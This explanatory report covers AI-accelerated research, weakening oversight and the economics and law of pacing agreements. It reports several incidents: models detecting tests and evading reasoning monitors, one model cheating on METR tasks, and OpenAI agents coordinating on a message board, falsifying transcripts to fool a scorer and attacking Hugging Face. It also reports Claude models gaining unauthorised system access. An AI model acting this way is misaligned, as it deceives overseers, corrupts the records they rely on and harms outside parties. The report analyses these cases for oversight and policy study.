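Anthropic let METR look for signs of recursive self-improvement inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's scores on clearly defined tasks were improving 1.9 times as fast as they had historically (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. However, this was not a controlled experiment, because there was no equivalent company working without AI for comparison, and gains on well-defined tasks might not carry over to research with vaguer goals.

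By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the measure, so METR's estimate deserves more weight.

### Whether oversight is keeping up

#### Tests that models recognise or cheat on

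An evaluation is useful only if a model behaves in the test as it would outside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped write, warned in February that models were increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use. Dangerous abilities might therefore go unnoticed until after release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document that accompanies the model, reported more signs than before that the model could detect when it was being tested. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages Mowshowitz quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026).

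A model might notice that a scenario looks artificial and still behave exactly as it would anywhere else, so recognising a test does not prove bad intent. But the evaluator then has no simple way to tell whether the model is behaving well only because it is being tested.

Cheating causes a more basic problem. In June METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated on some of the tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a horizon of about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. The old suite was also running out of difficult tasks, with only five of its 228 taking people 16 hours or more. METR has since added longer tasks, but many of their times are estimates, perhaps because it is much harder to find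 out how long a person needs for a month's work than for an hour's.

#### Reasoning that models no longer write out

Chain-of-thought monitoring, which Pachocki expects to become less reliable, has worked well because models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. That seems to be changing. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

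Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its plans in response. For years its main aim was to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts people could make sense of. Over the past year it has moved towards methods that could help within six to 18 months, including monitors that read a model's internal activity directly. If those monitors work, the loss of readable reasoning will matter less. Lindsey says the company urgently needs to improve and test them.

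#### Training that changes behaviour only in familiar situations

Oversight would matter less if developers could reliably train models to behave well. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. For instance, a model might learn not to falsify a financial report but still falsify a test result.

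*Teaching Claude Why*, which Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2026, is more encouraging. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. This is a case of generalisation, because giving advice is different from facing the dilemma oneself. Documents that explained how Claude should act and why also helped, as did stories about AIs behaving well. Training directly on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but not the results on separate audits.

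The two findings are compatible because only some kinds of training carry over to new situations, and developers are beginning to learn which. But Lindsey wrote seven months after *Teaching Claude Why* appeared, so its methods had evidently not solved the problem by December.

#### AI that does safety research

Perhaps the strongest challenge to the second premise is that AI could also speed up safety research. If it speeds up safety and capabilities research equally, the gap need not grow.

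*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 could reduce known failures in AI models. Each agent worked on one of ten failures, such as deception or sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. It read the literature, proposed a way to train the failure out of a small open-weight model, ran the training for about half an hour on a single chip, and used the test scores to improve its method. The best methods greatly reduced the failures while largely preserving the model's other abilities. They also worked in a separate set of long conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

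Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same tests, and the agents' best methods also did better than the researchers' methods. Starting an agent with a human researcher's idea did not improve its results.

All ten failures already had public tests, so an agent could check whether a change had helped. Chen and colleagues chose them partly for this reason, and noted that an automated researcher could be dangerous on problems where only human judgement can catch its mistakes. Many of the problems that most worry developers are like this. For example, no benchmark measures whether a model is hiding a goal that nobody has thought to look for.

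*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI models on this harder kind of problem. The models were shown 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked to pick the better one in each pair, judged by which one experienced researchers preferred after talking through their disagreements. Claude Fable 5 picked correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for an experienced researcher and 50 per cent for guessing. With only 92 pairs, a score can easily be five points off by luck. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

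A reader of the online version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had been given a fair chance. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable wrote very little and could not search the web. More effort might well raise the scores. The human figure also shows that experienced researchers often disagree about which safety research is worth doing, so even a perfect imitation of their preferences might not be good judgement. Still, the newer models were far better than their predecessors at software and mathematics, and Wang's results show no sign that they were better at judging research proposals.

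The agents that OpenAI's researchers criticise for poor judgement are also helping to build OpenAI's next models, so this weakness slows capability research too. But capability research often has a clear measure to improve, such as a benchmark result or the pretraining loss from the previous section, so a company can try a thousand changes and keep the ones that work. Safety researchers can do the same for sycophancy, but they can't yet measure whether a model would behave well if it knew that nobody was watching. AI therefore probably helps capability research more than it helps the hardest parts of safety research. This is an inference from a few studies, and a good automatic test for hidden goals would undermine it.

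#### Checking the work

Faster research also leaves people with more to check. OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October, The Rundown AI reported. The next day the company withdrew three of the manuscripts, after somebody found a sign error, and revised fourteen others. Mathematics is relatively easy to check because software can verify a formal proof, whereas a flawed safety experiment may look convincing.

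Companies' own risk assessments have had problems too. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research. Anthropic had concluded that the risk was low, but METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it. The outside review identified these problems, but it came three months after the report, and Anthropic had continued to build new models in the meantime.

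### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether AI can exploit weaknesses in software, but nobody had asked them to attack a real company.

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

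OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Some had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and many of these looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one of them started a message board that others could find. One agent's reasoning when it found the board began "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". About 1,200 agents joined over the next few days and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A few organised the work, assigning jobs to hundreds of others.

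The agents spent most of their effort trying to fool the program that would score their work. They expected it to search their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up this check. METR found false entries, all minor, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group.

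The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project on 11 July, and about 700 agents took part. Their written reasoning shows that agents joined even though they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks. The attack wound down on 12 July, after many of the agents' runs had ended. METR does not know why so many ended then.

#### What is in dispute

Accounts of the motive differ. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had first described the attack as an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since they already had a way to produce the answers but thought they could not safely use it. METR had access to more transcripts than the public has, but its small team relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read them, and its data did not capture a small fraction of the relevant activity. OpenAI published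 its own findings on the same day, but Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some information remained undisclosed.

People disagree more sharply about what the incident means. Amodei sees the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" and worries that in six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In *「超知能」近づく？*, Gebru and Bender (2026) argue that the incident was a security failure and that calling the model "rogue" shifts responsibility from the company to its product.

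Gebru and Bender are right that OpenAI was responsible for containing the test it chose to run. But the security failure explains how the agents were able to attack Hugging Face, not why they tried to. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests run without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

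Other cases make it harder to dismiss the July attack as a fluke. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August that during one of its tests Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR disclosed many of them in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a trial assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

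#### How the incident bears on the argument

The incident is good evidence that oversight can fail badly at a leading company. OpenAI's agents spent days coordinating when they were supposed to be isolated, and many of them were trying to corrupt the records people would use to check on them.

Most of the transcripts METR examined showed no falsified entries, and METR could work out what had happened largely because the agents wrote down their reasoning. The next investigation may be harder if newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

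The incident provides much less evidence about the third premise. Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. His forecast assumes that future agents will be much more capable and no better behaved, and that defences will not improve enough to stop them. The first assumption fits current trends. The others are much less certain, because companies have changed their practices since July and defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses before an attacker does. A run of similar incidents with growing damage would be strong evidence for Amodei's view. Similar incidents have recurred so far, but the public record does not show the damage growing.

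### How much of the evidence comes from the companies

Many of these findings come from the developers, whom some readers may suspect of exaggerating. The table shows separately who produced each finding and what outsiders have been able to check.

| Finding | Who produced it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons double about every 3.6 months | METR | Fithian and ErnestScribbler re-analysed METR's measurements |
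| Agents complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks | OpenAI | None of the individual tasks is public |
| Fable 5.2 scores 41.3 per cent on freelance projects | Anthropic | Mazeika and colleagues, not Anthropic, introduced the test |
| Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before | METR, working with Anthropic's data | Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence from the public |
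| Newer models' reasoning is harder to monitor | Anthropic and OpenAI, each on its own models | METR has studied both companies' monitoring systems |
| AI is poor at judging safety proposals | Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme | Wang reran the test on newer models |
| Automated researchers can reduce known failures | Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme | Others could repeat it, since the target models are open-weight |
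| Agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI and METR | METR read transcripts that remain private |
| Claude acted without authorisation in a government test | UK AI Security Institute | The institute ran the test itself |

The claim that capabilities are growing quickly has the best independent support. METR tests public models, others have reworked its numbers, and OpenAI's lower figures also support the claim. METR depends on AI companies for access and free use of their models, but this would not make it easy to invent a trend that outsiders can test.

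There is less independent evidence on oversight. The *International AI Safety Report*, METR's difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol and the British government's test all suggest that current methods have serious weaknesses. But the claim that monitoring is getting worse with each new model rests mostly on Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports about their own systems.

The embarrassing findings in those reports are not automatically reliable, because the companies have reasons to publish bad news as well as to hide it. A company that sells AI to businesses would presumably prefer not to tell its customers that its latest model is harder to monitor. But both companies are also asking for shared limits, and alarming findings help to make that case. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki warned of new dangers and called for mandatory safety rules over the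 same September weekend that OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research.

The developers' data does not always support their case. Naam used OpenAI's figures to argue that AI is far less capable than many people think, and some of the best evidence that safety research can keep up came from Anthropic's programme. A company that wanted only to frighten legislators would have had little reason to publish such results.

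The redactions are a bigger problem. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its October assessment. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. Naam called the redactions irresponsible for a company that says AI will soon double its pace of progress. Anthropic's reason is fair if its account of the danger is correct, since publishing methods for faster research would make the danger worse. But the redactions leave the public unable to judge some of the most important evidence for that account. METR could at least say that it had seen the evidence, that much of it was ambiguous, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure what to make of it.

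## Why the developers want an agreement between companies and countries

AI may be outrunning the tools for overseeing it, but Anthropic and OpenAI argue that a company that slowed down alone would mostly hand the lead to another. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic wrote in June that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little more. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

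Amanda Askell, a philosopher who has worked at both companies, and several co-authors had earlier described this as a collective action problem, in which all the developers would be better off if they cooperated but each thinks it does better by defecting. The employees who signed July's *Pacing the Frontier* statement made much the same argument, citing "intense competitive pressure". Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

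The history offers only weak support for the idea that competition keeps developers from slowing down. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking every developer to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead thinks none of them could be confident the others would follow. But Amodei says slowing down made little sense in 2023, so competition may not have been the reason Anthropic didn't pause.

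### A game with two companies

A simple game illustrates the argument. Companies A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, must each choose whether to slow down or race. If A expects B to slow down, it can get a payoff of 3 by slowing or 4 by racing, so it races. If A expects B to race, it can get 1 by slowing or 2 by racing, so it still races. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. A promise to slow down doesn't help by itself, because signing it doesn't change the payoffs.

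Now suppose that a company caught racing pays a penalty F, and that the chance of catching it is p. Racing then costs pF on average. Against a rival that slows down, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 − pF by racing. Against a rival that races, it gets 1 by slowing and 2 − pF by racing. Either way, slowing pays once

pF > 1

If inspectors catch every cheat, any penalty above 1 is enough. If they catch half, the penalty has to exceed 2, and if they catch one in a hundred, it has to exceed 100. If they catch nobody, no penalty works. This is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. They raise the chance of catching a cheat, and without them a treaty with severe penalties could deter less than one with modest penalties and good inspection.

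Inspectors also sometimes penalise honest companies by mistake. If an honest company is penalised with probability q, it is better off slowing only when (p − q)F > 1. A vague limit makes such mistakes more likely, so the unresolved problem of measuring capability also makes an agreement harder to keep.

#### What the model leaves out

Companies play this game repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose each company slows down until it sees the other race, then races forever. A company that cheats gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction d of the one before, the later losses add up to d/(1 − d), which is more than 1 whenever d is above one half. Companies that care enough about the future can therefore cooperate without a formal penalty, provided they can see what the others are doing. Recursive self-improvement weakens this argument,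 because if a few months' head start could decide who leads permanently, later rounds would matter too little to deter cheating.

Cooperation is harder with more companies because any one of them could cheat, and a company outside the agreement would get the reward for racing alone without breaking any promise. The game also assumes that both companies would rather slow down together than race together, but a company that thought the danger was small might not.

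Amodei thinks careful behaviour can bring commercial rewards too, an idea he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In the game, if recruits and customers were worth more than 1 to a company that slowed down, it would slow down regardless of what its rival did. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He now wants a law, so he evidently doesn't think the strategy is enough.

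The table also includes only the companies' payoffs. It would look the same if "slow" meant "charge high prices" and "race" meant "undercut the other company". Two sellers would each earn more if both kept prices high, but each would be tempted to undercut the other, so they would need monitoring and penalties to enforce a deal. Antitrust law prohibits such deals. The game therefore does not distinguish a safety agreement from a cartel. The difference is whether the public gains from the slowdown, which depends on the evidence about danger.

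### What happened when companies slowed down alone

OpenAI has paused training twice. The first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had moved resources towards safety. The second came in late September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

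On 23 October, about four weeks later, OpenAI said that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the company had by then tightened security and cut off internet access during frontier training. OpenAI made these safety improvements without waiting for anyone else. A pause by one company can do a lot to reduce the danger from its own models, but much less to reduce the danger that the whole industry is moving too fast.

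Anthropic's delay is a purer test of pacing. It put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the AI Futures Project's model, this postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or roughly a twentieth of the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues, so the delayed run can start with better methods than it would have had in November.

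Investors also did not seem worried that Anthropic would fall behind. Parekh noted a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading in a newly listed share is weak evidence, but a large competitive loss should have pushed the price down.

The developers' claim that a careful company loses ground has therefore not been seriously tested. Altman and Brockman say that September's pause hurt OpenAI. Four weeks without training could well matter when progress is fast, but the claim of harm is the company's own. Anthropic's delay was too small to show much. The logic of the game is sound if the payoffs are right, but nobody outside the companies knows how close the result of pausing alone comes to the payoff of 1. These cases show that companies can withstand short delays, so competition doesn't excuse a company from fixing a known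 fault in its own systems.

### The antitrust obstacle

Antitrust law might prevent even companies that trusted each other from making an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the *rule of reason*. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement without considering the justification. A standard example is a deal between competitors to restrict output, which a joint decision to delay new AI models closely resembles.

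Safety might not be an acceptable defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them.

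The legal risk depends on how the companies design a pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which developers test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the problem. Felstead compares several versions:

- If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. There is also little to stop a company from carrying on.
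- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still restricts another company's output.
- If the companies sign a formal pact with each other, they run the greatest risk.

Monitoring and penalties make pF large, but they also get companies into legal trouble because they help to prove that an agreement exists.

Antitrust law may also discourage milder forms of cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that antitrust scrutiny could deter companies from testing models together or sharing safety information. Companies have some reason to worry. By 21 September, nine days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow down, potentially harming paying subscribers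 (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Endorsing the same essay may not amount to an agreement, but a company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused.

Whether companies need an antitrust exemption is disputed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked several contributors about this in November, and one of the positions it offered them was that existing law can already recognise genuine safety cooperation. Felstead would prefer Congress to require developers to stop at specified thresholds. A company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. Anthropic's proposed law would therefore avoid most of the antitrust problem, while OpenAI's plan for developers to set limits by agreement would raise it directly.

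### The Banks–Schiff exemption

On 13 July, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, submitted an exemption as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It has two main parts (Congressional Record, 2026). The information-sharing clause would let companies exchange information and assistance to deal with AI security risks, including AI help with weapons, loss of human control, dangerous self-improvement, and theft of models by foreign adversaries. The delay clause would let them do the same to coordinate delaying or limiting training, development or release. They would first have to notify the Attorney General in writing, explaining the risk and the scope of the restriction.

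The amendment has some protections against abuse. A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove it acted in good faith and only for security. The Attorney General could ask a judge to stop companies that were not acting in good faith, and private parties could still sue over anything the exemption did not cover.

The protections are weaker, however, for delays, which matter most for pacing. The amendment's statement that it does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts applies only to the information-sharing clause. Companies would have to notify the Attorney General of a delay but would not need approval, and the government would have to keep the notice from the public. A court might still rule that companies fixing prices were not acting exclusively for security, so the omission does not give them permission to fix prices. But a customer would find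 it hard to challenge a delay without knowing its terms.

Ten days later the senators introduced a stand-alone bill. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) presented it as a defence against Chinese espionage and quoted supporters including Google and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The press release stressed guardrails against price-fixing and did not mention coordinated delays. In the House, Representative Bob Latta offered similar wording on delays in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation. No exemption had become law by the start of December.

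#### Would it license collusion?

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want new regulations and antitrust exemptions at the same time. Godoy (2026) noted in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* shows that the administration later took a similar view. Hanley and Rao (2026) dismissed the request for an exemption as a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, though they accepted that companies could hold safety talks under a suitable structure.

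A delay might last longer than a security risk requires. Suppose three companies are short of chips. Each would like to postpone an expensive new model and keep charging for the old one, but none will risk it while the others go ahead. They agree to wait six months, citing a real security risk that may have needed only two months to fix. To show that two months would have been enough, the Attorney General would need technical evidence that the companies hold.

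Real cases can be just as ambiguous. In September, Altman discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with OpenAI's staff. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at about the same time, the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of computing capacity. Nothing suggests that the shortage prompted the proposal, which also followed a series of security incidents. But a regulator asked to permit such a pause would have to work out which problem it was meant to solve.

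These objections apply more to this draft than to the idea of an exemption. Congress could require approval as well as notice, publish the terms of each delay, make every delay expire unless renewed, and extend the ban on price-fixing to the delay clause. Outside evaluators could advise on how much time a particular risk needs. Felstead also wants conditions that stop companies from using an exemption to hide ordinary collusion.

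### What governments have done

An American law or exemption would not bind a developer in China. On 21 September, OpenAI called on the United States to lead an international coalition on AI standards (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). Altman made a similar case to the UN Security Council that month. The Council can impose sanctions and authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so it is unlikely to limit either.

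President Xi Jinping and President Trump made some progress directly when Xi visited the United States that week, agreeing to share information on AI dangers. The White House also took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. If a swarm of escaped American AI agents attacked Chinese networks, the hotline could help keep Beijing from mistaking the attack for a deliberate one. But a hotline doesn't limit what anyone builds, and Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

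About 20 countries have moved ahead without either the United States or China. They could agree on tests and conditions that a developer would have to meet to sell AI in their markets. They would have less influence over a model that a company trained in the United States or China and used only internally, and recursive self-improvement would happen during internal use.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Hassabis endorsed it on 30 November and looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right", according to VandeHei and Allen. Almost any government could sign up to the principle, but turning it into a limit that inspectors could check would be harder.

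### Whether China would join

China has obvious reasons to be wary of US-led standards. Trump explained his refusal to slow down by saying that America was "leading China by a lot" and would stay ahead. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. Each policy may be sensible by itself, but together they could look to Beijing like an attempt to preserve America's lead. To agree, China would have to believe that slowing down together, even while it was behind, was better than racing.

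Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much depends on whether China agrees. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Lifland thinks making very advanced AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

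The need for an international agreement depends mainly on how long safety research will take, and nobody has a reliable estimate. If a year or two is enough, as Amodei hopes, the United States could gain much of the benefit of a slowdown by acting alone. If it takes a decade, a domestic slowdown would only change which country reaches the dangerous systems first.

Sacks thinks acting at home is better than waiting for a treaty. He has a point about timing, since a treaty could take years and American companies train many of the most capable models. Acting at home is also consistent with Amodei's plan, which doesn't make domestic steps wait for a deal with China. But the argument supports some kind of domestic action, not necessarily the product liability that Sacks prefers, and Lifland's worry about the length of the lead would remain.

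### What an atomic agency for AI could inspect

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for overseeing AI, but AI shares only some of the physical advantages that help the agency's inspectors detect diverted nuclear material. Making a bomb takes enriched uranium or plutonium, producing either takes large specialised plants, and both give off radiation that instruments can detect.

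| What inspectors need to know | Nuclear material | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Where the work happens | Reactors, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants | Large data centres, which need a lot of electricity |
| What they can count | Uranium and plutonium, by weight | Chips, though better methods get more from each one |
| Whether the use is allowed | Samples show how enriched the uranium is | The same chips can train a model or serve customers |
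| Whether anything is missing | A theft leaves less material behind | A stolen copy leaves the original in place |
| Whether the result is safe | Not something they need to decide when checking for diversion | No agreed test exists |

The comparison works best for hardware, so it favours rules such as Lifland's cap on computing power. A site big enough for frontier training would be hard to hide, at least while training needs so many chips. But after counting the chips, inspectors would still have to examine what they are running to tell research from ordinary use.

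A limit on capability, as Amodei and OpenAI propose, would be much harder to verify abroad. Inspectors would need to test unreleased models and check that the company had not kept a better one elsewhere. Embedded evaluators could help do this inside an American company. But China seems very unlikely to admit American evaluators to its leading developers, or the United States to admit Chinese ones, because the access needed to check a model could also help someone copy it. Engineers might design equipment that confirms how chips are used without revealing the model, but both governments would have to trust that equipment.

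An AI agency would also face different politics. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries, including the United States and China, keep nuclear weapons, and the atomic agency mainly checks that other countries do not acquire them. An AI agency would have to inspect the countries leading in AI, including the United States and China. The atomic agency can refer a violation to the Security Council, but the same five countries have vetoes there, so an AI agency built on that model might detect cheating by either country but could not rely on the council to punish it. The main penalty would be that the other country started racing again, which would deter cheating only if inspectors caught it early enough for that country to catch up.

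## Whether the rules would protect the companies that ask for them

A law that binds every frontier developer could stop a careless company from overtaking a careful one, but it could also prevent new companies from overtaking either. Economists have studied this side effect for more than fifty years, mostly in industries such as trucking, coal and banking, and their work suggests what to look for in an AI bill.

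### The economics of capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually seek out regulation and gain more from it than the public does. A government can give an industry subsidies, keep out new firms, hold back substitute products or help fix prices. The gains go to a few firms that each have a lot at stake, while the cost is spread across millions of customers who each lose too little to oppose it.

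Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railways over short distances. The limits tended to be looser where farms used many trucks, and where most rail freight travelled too far for trucks to compete. In AI, a licensing requirement would control who could enter the market, and a restriction on open-weight models would hold back a substitute for the services that OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

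Stigler's theory hardly accounts for people who want a rule because they think it is right. Bruce Yandle included them in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers benefited because the legal shops closed for the day. A politician could please both groups and mention only the Baptists. The two groups did not need to conspire, and the bootleggers' profits did not affect whether the Baptists were right about alcohol.

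The bootleggers may have more influence over the details of a rule than over whether it exists. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler described an example in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981). In 1977 Congress effectively required new coal-fired power stations to fit scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal from the western states. Environmentalists got a clean-air law, and eastern mines kept customers who might otherwise have switched to western coal.

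Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a company can profit from a rule that costs it money. Suppose a rule adds c to a leading firm's cost for each unit it sells. The rule costs its rivals more, so they raise their prices or leave the market, and the leading firm can charge Δp more. If it still sells Q units, its profit changes by

(Δp − c) × Q

and it gains whenever Δp is greater than c. Oliver Williamson had described such a case in American coal mining in 1968. Large mechanised mines could live with a high union wage across the industry, because small mines needed more labour for each ton and suffered more.

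A motive and an opportunity do not prove capture, though. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), thought that scholars had been too quick to diagnose it. By their standard, a critic must say what the public interest demands, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately caused a good part of the move. They also separate strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still does more good than harm and the usual remedy is to repair it.

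### The charge as critics make it about AI

Sacks's version is about fixed costs. VandeHei and Allen quoted him as writing that large developers can absorb them, "especially when their product is a single model family", but that they do not work for "the long tail of small custom models proliferating in the enterprise". On 17 October he had attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as accepting that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warning that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks also thinks the danger is exaggerated, so he would naturally object to even a modest cost for what he sees as little benefit. He told CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that worry about AI was "becoming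 a panic".

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, is more worried about who writes the rules. In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, which Cohere published the day after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but called the leading developers' plan a cartel. He cites credit ratings as one precedent. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave official status to three rating agencies without publishing criteria that would let others qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still three, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

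The commission recognised a few other rating agencies, but mergers brought the number back to three. Congress opened the system to new applicants in 2006, and several joined, yet the three old agencies still issue the great majority of ratings. The official barrier probably helped them, but they kept their lead after Congress removed it. An AI regulator would do better to publish its entry criteria at the start than thirty years later, as happened with the rating agencies.

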